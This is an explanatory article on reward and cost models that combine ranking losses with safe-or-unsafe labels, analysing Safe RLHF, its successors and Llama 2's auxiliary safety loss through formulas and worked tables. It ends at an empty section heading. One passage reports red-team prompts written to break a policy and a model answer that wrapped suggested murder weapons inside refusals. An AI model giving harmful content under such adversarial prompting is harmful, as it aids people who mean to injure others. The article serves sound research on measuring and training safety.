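# Combining ranking losses with safe-or-unsafe classification in reward models

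## What rankings leave undetermined and what safety labels add

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use the number to train a language model or to choose among several of its outputs. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers turn human judgments into a score and then adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. A reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses is called a cost model.

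Most of the human judgments are comparisons, in which a rater looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or, when the subject is harm, the worse one. The choice doesn't show whether either response is safe, because the rater could make the same pick if both were harmless or both were dangerous. Some developers therefore also collect safety labels, which are raters' absolute judgments that a single response is safe or unsafe. A classification term in the training loss pushes each response's score to one side of zero or the other according to its label. The best-known example is the cost model that Dai, Pan and colleagues built in *Safe RLHF* (2023). The same score then has to rank responses and classify them as safe or unsafe, and it is open to question whether the classification is a calibrated judgment of acceptability or a ranking with a cut-off.

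### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned from all 6 to 36 resulting comparisons. The preference for comparisons is older than language models. In educational assessment, the usual reason for it, cited in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), is that people are better at saying which of two essays is stronger than at giving one essay a mark.

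Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each response has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula becomes

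P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the scores is thus the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice), so a difference of zero means even odds.

The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made:

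ranking loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the other response).

The loss is 0.693 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.127 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 2.127 when it is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

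### The missing zero

Adding any amount c to the scores of both responses A and B to a prompt x leaves the gap between them unchanged, because (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The predicted probability and the ranking loss depend only on this gap, so they don't change either. The amount c can differ from prompt to prompt.

The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair. The pairs (3, 1) and (−1, −3) both have a gap of 2, so both give a predicted preference of 88% and a loss of 0.127. Suppose a cost model scores two answers about getting a wine stain out of a shirt and two about burgling a house, and raters agree on which answer in each pair is worse. The ranking loss is the same whether the stain answers get (3, 1) and the burglary answers get (−1, −3), the scores are the other way round, or both pairs get (3, 1).

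Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. This was a practical problem for them because they wanted to combine several reward models, for instance by taking the median score, and a median is meaningless if each model's scores for the prompt have a different offset.

One might suspect that the freedom exists only on paper, since a trained network has to settle on some offset and might settle on a sensible one. The evidence is mixed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored a set of rated responses with six reward models of seven to eight billion parameters. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the scores lay between prompts, while the human ratings of the same responses varied hardly at all from one prompt to the next. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one part of a dataset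 kept 46 to 60% of those in a sister dataset, for five of the six models. (Some of that jump may reflect real differences between the datasets, and three of the six models had learned from ratings, so the freedom in the ranking loss can't be the whole explanation.)

The offsets also carried some information about quality. On the first dataset, where average quality does differ between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's mean score from separately generated responses and subtracted it. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts got worse for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a model trained only on comparisons. Networks evidently learn something about absolute quality that the ranking loss does not require. How much they learn depends on chance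 and architecture, so it is a poor basis for a safety threshold.

The gap matters most where a system must pick a response. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that on a hard prompt this may be the least bad of N unacceptable responses. In their experiments, the number of such false acceptances more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

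### Zeros by convention

Developers had ways of setting a zero point for reward scores before anyone added safety labels. The simplest is to shift every score by the same constant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT team chose the constant so that demonstrations written by its raters scored 0 on average. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the same step with human-written summaries. The purpose was to normalize the scores before reinforcement learning. A score of 0 then means that a response is about as good as the average demonstration, so a harmless response may score well below 0. Because the constant is the same for all prompts, each prompt also keeps its own offset.

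A centring penalty does act on each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues penalize the square of the sum of the two scores in a comparison, which draws the sum toward zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the same penalty to a reward model for mathematical reasoning, with the stated aim of a score distribution symmetric around zero:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + λ (r(A) + r(B))²,

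where A is the preferred response and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty removes the indeterminacy, but it places zero at the midpoint of whichever two answers the rater compared. At a gap of 2, the penalty is smallest when the scores are (1, −1), for the stain answers as well as the burglary answers. The worse of the two harmless answers therefore lands on the harmful side, and the milder of the two dangerous answers lands on the harmless side. The midpoint would be a reasonable boundary if every comparison paired a correct proof with a wrong one, but comparisons of harm are not guaranteed to pair a harmless answer with a harmful one.

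### What the label adds

Code a safety label as s = +1 for unsafe and s = −1 for safe, and let C be the cost model's score for the response. The logistic classification loss is

classification loss = −log σ(s · C).

The classification loss is small when the score has the same sign as the label, and grows roughly in proportion to the score's distance from zero when the signs differ. If raters label both answers safe in the earlier example, the scores (3, 1) have a classification loss of 3.05 + 1.31 = 4.36, and the scores (−1, −3) have a loss of 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36. If raters label both answers unsafe, the two totals swap. In both cases, the classification loss differs by 4 between two pairs of scores that have the same ranking loss.

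A safety label acts as a comparison between a response and an alternative whose score is fixed. Rho and Lee make this comparison explicit in a related design, in which raters may reject all the responses offered. Rejection counts as one more option with a score fixed at 0, and a response's score is then the log-odds that a rater would choose it over rejection. (A positive score marks an acceptable response here, but an unsafe one in a cost model.) They let the standard of acceptability vary with the prompt, since a factual question leaves less room for error than a request for a poem. The model includes that standard in the score instead of estimating it separately.

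Minimizing the classification loss also gives log-odds. Suppose that a share p of raters would label a response unsafe. The average loss is then −p log σ(C) − (1 − p) log σ(−C). Its derivative with respect to C is σ(C) − p, so the minimum is at C = log(p / (1 − p)). A response that 70% of raters call unsafe should score 0.85. A score of 0, where the model switches from safe to unsafe, means that raters are evenly divided, provided that the classification loss acts alone and the network can fit it exactly. Adding a ranking loss on the same score may change that meaning.

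How tightly the labels fix the zero point depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers. If one answer to a prompt is safe, the other is unsafe, and their scores differ by 2, the offset can shift by less than 2 points in total before one score crosses to the wrong side of zero. If both answers are safe, the labels only require their scores to stay below zero, and they can fall as far as the rest of the loss allows.

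The proportion of each label in the training data also affects the scores, and Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing it. Suppose raters accept 80% of responses, and a developer resamples the data until acceptances and rejections are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by 1.39, so a response that 80% of raters would accept scores zero. Adding extra unsafe answers to a safety dataset also lowers the scores, so the model classifies more responses as unsafe.

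The loss constrains the offset only for prompts that have labels in the training data. For a new prompt, the position of zero is a prediction, which will be right to the extent that whatever separated safe from unsafe answers in training also separates them here. Some evidence suggests that absolute judgments carry over to new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's mean score to its mean helpfulness rating, then tested them on prompts held out from training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). The model with the term chose a better top 30% across prompts, by 0.118 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Both differences are small, and the ratings measured helpfulness, so the experiment supports the principle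 but provides little evidence about how well a safety boundary would generalize to new prompts.

Labels can also require more speculation from raters than comparisons do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the team first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The team replaced it with more specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gives harmful advice. They used the answers to evaluate the models, and the reward model's loss included only the rankings.

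### Order, side and probability

A cost score might support three different claims, and they need different tests.

- The score puts responses to the same prompt in the right order. The test is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the scores order as the raters did.
- The score puts a response on the right side of the zero line. The test is classification accuracy, the share of test responses on the side that their safety label names.
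- The size of the score is a calibrated probability. Of the responses to which the model gives a 70% chance of being unsafe, about 70% should turn out to carry the label "unsafe".

Order can be perfect while every side is wrong, as in these invented scores:

| Request | Answer | Safety label | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a wine stain out of a shirt | Diluted bleach, with a warning to open a window | safe | 3 |
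| Getting a wine stain out of a shirt | Salt and cold water | safe | 1 |
| Burgling a neighbour's house | A full plan | unsafe | −1 |
| Burgling a neighbour's house | A few hints on timing | unsafe | −3 |

The more harmful answer to each request has the higher score, so ranking accuracy is 100%. Classification accuracy is 0%.

Order and side can also both be right while the probabilities are wrong. Suppose that ten raters label each of four answers to one prompt, and the majority decides which side is correct:

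| Answer | Cost score | Implied chance of "unsafe" | Raters who chose "unsafe" | Score that would match the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 98% | 8 of 10 | 1.39 |
| B | 2 | 88% | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |
| C | −2 | 12% | 4 of 10 | −0.41 |
| D | −4 | 2% | 2 of 10 | −1.39 |

These scores work as they stand for someone who only wants to block A and B. But someone using them to block anything with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe would release D, even though two in ten raters rejected it.

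*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* observes that when the task is to rank positive cases above negative ones, any strictly increasing transformation of the true probability that a case is positive gives an optimal ranking. For example, adding 5 to every score or cubing every score leaves the order unchanged. So even a perfect ranking of all responses to all prompts would not determine where the line between safe and unsafe falls or how likely each response is to be safe.

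A model that closely estimates each response's true probability of being unsafe must also rank responses well. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) derives upper limits on a model's excess ranking error from its excess loss as an estimator of probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee good ranking, because it concerns averages over groups of responses. If 30% of the test responses are unsafe, a cost model that gives every test response a score of −0.85 is perfectly calibrated and has a classification accuracy of 70%, but it can't rank any response above another.

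## The cost model in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained the cost model of Safe RLHF alongside a separate reward model for helpfulness, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and detailed advice would be more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal. A rater who gives one overall verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harm without recording how. They therefore trained the reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, with the ordinary ranking loss, and the cost model on comparisons of harm and on safety labels. The policy training then used the cost model's zero line to set a limit on average harm.

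Both scoring models started from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

### Two judgments about each response

The raters worked in two stages. They first labeled each response safe or unsafe, reading it together with its prompt. The guidelines listed 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk, however slight, in any category.

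The raters then compared responses to the same prompt in pairs, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Each prompt had three to six responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. The two responses in a pair could both be safe or both be unsafe.

The responses came from whatever policy the team was training at the time. In the first of three rounds this was Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions. The later rounds used the policies that Safe RLHF had already trained, so the share of safe responses grew:

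| Round | Pairs with both safe | Pairs with one of each | Pairs with both unsafe | Unsafe share of all responses in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 | 51% |
| 2 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 | 30% |
| 3 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 | 11% |

(The last column follows from the pair counts. It gives more weight to a response that appears in more pairs.)

Mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe response, never made up more than 18% of the data. They matter for the zero line because their two scores must fall on opposite sides of it. In the other pairs, both responses have the same safety label, so only the comparison indicates which is worse.

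Dai and colleagues report an agreement rate of 66.53% for safety, against 61.65% when raters gave a single overall preference. If the first figure is the rate at which two raters picked the same response as more harmful, it limits how accurately a model can predict a rater's rankings. Two raters who each side with the majority 79% of the time would agree on about 67% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater at most 79% of the time, and less if the disagreement was concentrated in some of the pairs. The final data may be cleaner than this suggests, because the researchers checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of those judgments.

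### The loss, term by term

Call the more harmful response in a pair W and the other one L. The letters stand for "winner" and "loser", and in the cost model the winner is the worse response. As before, s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and C is the cost score. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(C(W) − C(L)) − log σ(s_W · C(W)) − log σ(s_L · C(L)) + μ · (average of C(W)² and C(L)²).

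The first term is the ranking loss, and the next two are the classification losses for the two responses. The last term penalizes large scores of either sign, and the constant μ sets its strength.

The cost model's loss has no coefficient to balance ranking against classification, so each comparison contributes one ranking term and two classification terms, all with equal weight. The loss is averaged over pairs, so a response's safety label counts once for every pair that contains it. If all pairs are compared, each label counts twice when a prompt has three responses and five times when it has six.

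Take the two answers about burgling a house from the earlier example, and suppose that raters labelled both unsafe and judged the full plan worse than the hints on timing. With μ at 0.01, the loss for two possible sets of scores is:

| Term | Plan 1.5, hints −0.5 | Plan 2.5, hints 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Classification of the plan | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Classification of the hints | 0.97 | 0.47 |
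| Penalty on large scores | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.31 | 0.71 |

The two scores are 2 points apart in both columns, so the ranking loss doesn't change. Raising both scores by one point moves the hints' score above zero and almost halves the total loss.

The slopes of the terms show how training would move the scores. At a score of −0.5, the ranking term pushes the score of the hints down with a strength of 0.12, to widen the gap, while the label term pushes it up with a strength of 0.62, so the score rises. The terms conflict in this way for the milder response in every pair where both are unsafe, and for the worse response in every pair where both are safe. In a mixed pair they act in the same direction, provided that raters judged the unsafe response to be the worse one.

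### A comparison with an imaginary response

Dai and colleagues argue that the classification term is itself a Bradley-Terry comparison, much like the choice between a response and rejection in Rho and Lee's design. Each response is compared with an imagined, or virtual, response to the same prompt that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that a rater would judge response A more harmful than this virtual response is σ(C(A)). An "unsafe" label means that A was judged more harmful. A "safe" label means that the virtual response was judged more harmful, which has probability σ(−C(A)). The classification losses are the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

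The virtual response needs no text, because only its score enters the formula. Each pair provides three comparisons: W with L, W with the boundary, and L with the boundary.

The argument assumes that labels and comparisons measure the same quantity, and that the boundary between safe and unsafe is a single point on its scale. The guidelines don't guarantee this. A label depends on whether a response poses a risk in any of 14 categories, while a comparison concerns how harmful the response is overall. Suppose someone asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour. One answer recommends a friendly talk but calls the neighbour a vulgar name, and a rater labels it unsafe for offensive language. Another recommends a petty feud, which the rater labels safe because it falls into none of the categories, but judges more harmful than the first answer. No scores can fit both labels and the comparison, because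 the second answer would need a score below zero that is also higher than the first answer's score, which must be above zero. Dai and colleagues don't report how often raters judged a safe response to be more harmful than the unsafe response it was paired with.

The argument also assumes that raters are equally consistent when labeling responses and when comparing them. Suppose nine in ten raters label response A unsafe and nine in ten label response B safe. The scores that match these labels are 2.2 and −2.2, a gap of 4.4, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 99% of raters will pick A as the more harmful. If only nine in ten do, fitting the comparisons requires a gap of 2.2, with scores such as 1.1 and −1.1. But a score of 1.1 implies that only 75% of raters would label A unsafe. A separate scale factor for the labels would remove this conflict, but the Safe RLHF loss doesn't include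 one.

### The penalty on large scores

Dai and colleagues added the squared-score penalty to help the model generalize and to stabilize training. They set μ to 0 in the first round and to 0.01 in the second and third.

Without the penalty, scores can grow indefinitely when the judgments are consistent, because moving the scores further apart in a mixed pair on which all raters agree always reduces the loss. With μ at 0.01, the loss for such a pair is lowest when the scores are about 3.4 and −3.4, which correspond to a 97% and a 3% chance of being unsafe. The penalty mostly reduces extreme scores and hardly changes those near zero. For a response that 70% of raters call unsafe, it lowers the score that minimizes the loss only from 0.85 to 0.81. The penalty never changes the sign of the score for a response judged only by its label.

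The first round had no such restraint. Dai and colleagues plotted its test scores on a cost axis that runs from −20 to 20, and a score of 10 already implies a 99.995% chance that the response is unsafe.

### Accuracy on the test sets

The accuracies for the three rounds, and for a unified model trained on data from all of them, are as follows:

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy | Accuracy of giving every response the commoner label |
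|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% | 51% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% | 70% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% | 89% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% | depends on the balance of the test set |

The last column is a rough baseline calculated from the pair counts above. It assumes that each round's test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe responses as that round's pairs.

The ranking accuracies are good if the ceiling is near 79%. The classification accuracies are harder to judge. In the first round, the two labels were about equally common, so 95.62% is far better than guessing. By the third round, about 89% of the responses in the pairs were safe, so labeling every response safe could have beaten the cost model's accuracy without catching a single unsafe response. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how well the third cost model detects harm. The share of unsafe responses that it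 places above zero would be more informative, but Dai and colleagues don't give it. The unified model's result is easier to interpret because they describe its data as "evenly balanced". If that means equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, guessing would score 50%.

Dai and colleagues don't explain why classification accuracy fell by 11 points between the first round and the second. The penalty is an unlikely cause because it has so little effect on scores near the zero line. The prompts and responses had become harder. From the second round on, researchers added prompts written to break the current policy, 464 in that round and 636 in the next. In one successful attack, a researcher asked the first round's policy about the ideal murder weapon. The answer opened and closed with a refusal but suggested several weapons in between. Dai and colleagues call this pattern partial harmfulness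 and regard it as an intermediate stage in making a model both helpful and harmless. A classifier is more likely to misjudge such answers than a plain refusal or compliance.

The 2023 version, including its appendices, doesn't report any measure of calibration. The published accuracies allow a partial check, because a calibrated model's average confidence in the side it picks must equal its classification accuracy. If a calibrated model's scores were all equally far from zero, that distance would be 3.1 in the first round and 1.8 in the third. A calibrated model with some scores of 10 or more would therefore also need many scores close to zero. The wide axis of the first-round plot gives some reason to suspect overconfidence, but it doesn't establish it.

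### Training with only one kind of judgment

Two experiments in the ICLR version separate the contributions of the comparisons and the labels. In one, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's harm comparisons with the ranking loss alone. It ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly and gave 55.4% of responses a cost with the correct sign. The model trained with both kinds of loss reached 74.47% and 95.62%.

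The 55.4% accuracy isn't surprising, since the ranking loss doesn't determine where zero falls. A fairer test would use the cut-off that best separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues don't report the accuracy at that cut-off, but they plotted the scores and concluded that no threshold was usable because safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much. One would expect this overlap if each prompt had its own offset.

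The 5-point rise in ranking accuracy is more interesting, because one might expect the labels to interfere with the ranking. Dai and colleagues think that learning the labels probably helped the model predict the comparisons. This is plausible, since a label gives some information about order in mixed pairs and also teaches the network what harmful content looks like across prompts. But they report only one comparison and don't indicate how much accuracy varies between training runs.

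In the other experiment, Dai and colleagues kept the labels but dropped the comparisons. They trained a policy with the logits of a safety classifier (its raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) in place of the cost scores. They report that this improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. In their view, the comparisons give the policy a direction to improve in, while the labels supply the threshold.

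The result fits that explanation. A classifier isn't trained on which of two safe answers is safer, or which of two unsafe answers is worse, so its scores may guide the policy poorly within each class. But the way the team measured harmlessness limits this conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of Alpaca-7B and gave both answers a harmlessness score from 0 to 10. A policy whose answers are barely safe can score lower than one whose answers are very safe, even if both produce equally few unsafe answers. The measure thus rewards the same differences in degree that a model learns from comparisons.

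The judging instructions, which Dai and colleagues print in full, also tell GPT-4 to consider helpfulness. It should favour answers that follow the user's instructions and expect more helpful information from an answer that is already harmless. A policy that learned to give short refusals would therefore lose points for being unhelpful, even if the refusals were harmless.

Dai and colleagues also don't report the classifier's accuracy. Its logits may have been larger or smaller than the cost scores, which could change the balance between harm and helpfulness during policy training. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as a training signal for the policy, but it can't show whether the combined loss classifies responses better or worse than a classifier would. A later method, CS-RLHF, is based on the claim that the ranking loss overwhelms the labels.

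### A claim of calibration

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University later used the same method with more data in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collecting safety labels for 265,000 responses, along with 166,800 comparisons. They extended the list of harms to 19 categories and graded unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. GPT-4 proposed labels with an analysis, and human annotators used these to make their own decisions. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed in 82.3% of cases, though this may be partly because the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

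The cost loss in Ji and colleagues' paper contains only the two classification terms. The ranking term was probably left out by mistake, because the accompanying text describes a ranking loss with classification terms added, and a later passage refers to training with a pairwise ranking loss.

Ji and colleagues also claim that the cost score is "well-calibrated" against human judgment, a claim absent from the original work. They asked annotators to grade the safety of responses on a scale similar to a four-point one, where grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe, and plotted cost scores against the grades. Scores fell as the grades rose and crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, which was also the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe.

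This is useful evidence about the zero line because the annotators made these judgments separately from the training labels, and some of the responses came from language models that hadn't contributed to the training data. But the plot doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, in the sense that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If every cost score were multiplied by five, the curve would still fall with rising grades and cross zero at the same place, but a score of 0.85, which implies a 70% chance of being unsafe, would become 4.25, which implies 99%.

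The main text reports neither ranking nor classification accuracy for this cost model. It does report that a separate moderation model, trained on the dataset's labels to detect unsafe content, classified 93% of test responses correctly and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. A matching figure for the cost model would have shown whether the ranking loss reduces classification accuracy, and by how much.

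### A weight on the labels

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to language models that take images as well as text. They found that a plain choice between safe and unsafe worked badly for such prompts, because annotators attended to different parts of an image and gave inconsistent labels. So they defined a seven-point scale, from −3 for the most harmful responses to 3 for the safest. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal with warnings and advice gets 2 or 3. The scale also suggests how to compare two safe responses, since the one with better warnings counts as safer.

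Their cost loss adds a constant k:

loss = ranking loss + k · (classification loss of W + classification loss of L).

Setting k to 1 gives the original loss without the penalty. Setting it to 0 leaves only the ranking loss, which makes the zero line arbitrary again. As k grows, the cost model behaves more like a plain classifier. In the burglary example, the ranking term pushed the hints' score down with a strength of 0.12, and the label term pushed it up with a strength of 0.62. Because k multiplies the label term, the score rises from −0.5 only if k is above 0.19. At a smaller k, the score would fall further, even though raters had labelled the hints unsafe.

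An experiment that varied k could show directly how much ranking accuracy a developer gives up for better classification, or whether there is any trade-off at all. The main text of *Safe RLHF-V* reports no such experiment and doesn't state the value of k. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead:

| Training examples | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
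| 5,000 | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| 15,000 | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| 20,000 | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| 25,000 | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| 30,000 | 80.4% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 examples, the cost model's ranking accuracy was close to chance, and its classification accuracy may have been too. The precision and error rates that Ji and colleagues report for a separate safety classifier imply that about 63% of the responses in its test set were unsafe. On a similar test set, calling every response unsafe would have been almost as accurate as the cost model. A reward model for helpfulness reached 82.2% accuracy with the same number of examples, so harm was harder to learn than helpfulness from few examples.

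Ranking and classification accuracy then both rose by more than 20 points between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. This suggests that the network uses much the same features to rank and classify responses, at least early in training. Later gains were small on both measures, and neither accuracy improved at the expense of the other.

The separate classifier reached 78% accuracy when trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and 85% when also trained on severity grades. The cost model's accuracy was higher, at 89.7%, which suggests that a ranking loss doesn't necessarily make classification worse. The comparison is loose, though, because Ji and colleagues don't say whether the two models were tested on the same responses, and the classifier had a different training objective and may have had a different starting point.

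## The auxiliary safety loss in Llama 2's reward model

Meta also combined comparisons with safety labels in 2023, when it trained the chat versions of its Llama 2 language models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model resembles the cost model of Safe RLHF, except that a high score means a safe response. Meta also passed the raw score through the logistic function, which maps zero to 0.5.

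### Two models and a margin

Touvron and colleagues trained two separate reward models because a single one would have had to both pick the better response to a prompt and tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Both models started from checkpoints of the chat model, because a reward model that knew less than the chat model might have favoured made-up answers.

Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. In the safety sessions, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, chose the safer response, and added safety labels. In 18% of the resulting pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so about 44% of the responses in these pairs were unsafe.

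The team left out every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people should prefer the safer response. In mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe response, the comparison and the labels therefore never contradict each other, whereas they could in Safe RLHF's data. If the team filtered its test set the same way, mixed pairs were also easier to rank there than in unfiltered data.

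To use the raters' four grades, Touvron and colleagues added a margin m to the ranking loss:

ranking loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(other) − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins in the ranking loss. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Average accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. Accuracy rose most on pairs where one response was rated "significantly better", from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones.

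With the margin, the zero point is still arbitrary, and the score gap no longer equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer A to B, and all ten call the difference significant. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which correctly implies 90%. A margin of 1 raises that gap to 3.1, and a margin of 3 raises it to 5.1, which would imply that 99.4% of raters prefer A. Touvron and colleagues saw the effect in their test scores, which split into two groups near the extremes, and they recommended work on reward calibration. They report this experiment only for the helpfulness model.

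### The ablation

Touvron and colleagues say the auxiliary safety loss was meant to teach the safety model to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, but they give no formula or weight for it in either their account of reward modelling or the appendix on this experiment. The obvious candidate is a logistic classification loss like the one in Safe RLHF, with the signs reversed. The loss probably applied to only part of the training data, because the mix also included harm comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, and about 10% of it was helpfulness data.

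The team trained the safety model with and without the extra loss and tested both versions on Meta's own safety comparisons:

| Measure | Without the auxiliary loss | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% | +0.8 |
| Ranking accuracy, safe against unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% | +1.3 |
| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% | +0.9 |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% | +0.4 |
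| Recall of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% | +17.4 |

Recall is the share of unsafe responses that score below the threshold. The share that didn't fell from 27% to under 10%, while the order within pairs hardly changed. Touvron and colleagues give no error margins, so the smaller gains in ranking accuracy could be chance. Dai and colleagues found a larger gain of 5 points when they added labels to comparisons. Both experiments at least suggest that the labels don't harm the ranking.

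Average ranking accuracy is a poor measure of safety here because in more than four-fifths of the pairs, the responses are either both safe or both unsafe. Even the model trained with the auxiliary loss ordered these pairs only a little better than chance. The helpfulness model, which was trained only partly on safety comparisons, ordered 62.8% of the safety pairs correctly, within two percentage points of the safety model.

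### Shifting scores or separating them

Touvron and colleagues conclude from the higher recall that the auxiliary loss gives a better safety signal for training the policy. Recall alone can't establish this, because a model that scores every response below 0.5 has a recall of 100%. The comparison also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of safe responses scored below 0.5, which the ablation doesn't include.

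The model without the auxiliary loss makes the problem worse. If it learned only from comparisons, nothing in its training gave the value 0.5 a meaning, and its recall of 73.0% depends partly on where its scores happened to settle. In the invented example below, the threshold is a raw score of zero, which equals 0.5 after the logistic function, and higher scores are safer:

| Request | Answer | Safety label | Original score | All scores lowered by 2 | Only burglary scores lowered by 2 |
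|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a wine stain | Salt and cold water | safe | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Removing a wine stain | Diluted bleach, with a warning | safe | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Burgling a house | A few hints on timing | unsafe | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Burgling a house | A full plan | unsafe | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Losing ten kilos in a month | Advice to see a doctor | safe | 3 | 1 | 3 |
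| Losing ten kilos in a month | Two weeks without food | unsafe | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Reading a partner's messages | Advice to talk to the partner | safe | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reading a partner's messages | Steps for installing spyware | unsafe | −1.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| **Unsafe answers below zero** | | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Safe answers below zero** | | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Recall rises from 75% to 100% in both altered columns. Lowering every score also pushes both stain answers below zero, and a developer could get the same result without retraining by moving the threshold from 0 to 2. Lowering only the burglary scores separates safe from unsafe answers across prompts, which no single threshold could do with the original scores.

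Ranking accuracy (100%) and ranking loss are the same in all three columns. So the nearly flat ranking accuracy in Meta's ablation doesn't rule out an improvement. The auxiliary loss may have corrected the offsets between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt can't detect.

The gain in recall probably came from both better separation of safe and unsafe responses and a shift in the scores. A shift alone can't explain why accuracy on mixed pairs rose from 93.0% to 94.3%, because it doesn't change the order within each pair. A logistic classification loss penalizes false alarms as well as misses, so training would be unlikely to shift most safe responses below the threshold. But if the comparison-only model's scores were too high, simply shifting them down could have lowered the loss and raised recall considerably. Comparing the two models' false-alarm rates at equal recall would show how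 much of the gain came from better separation.

### The gate in policy training

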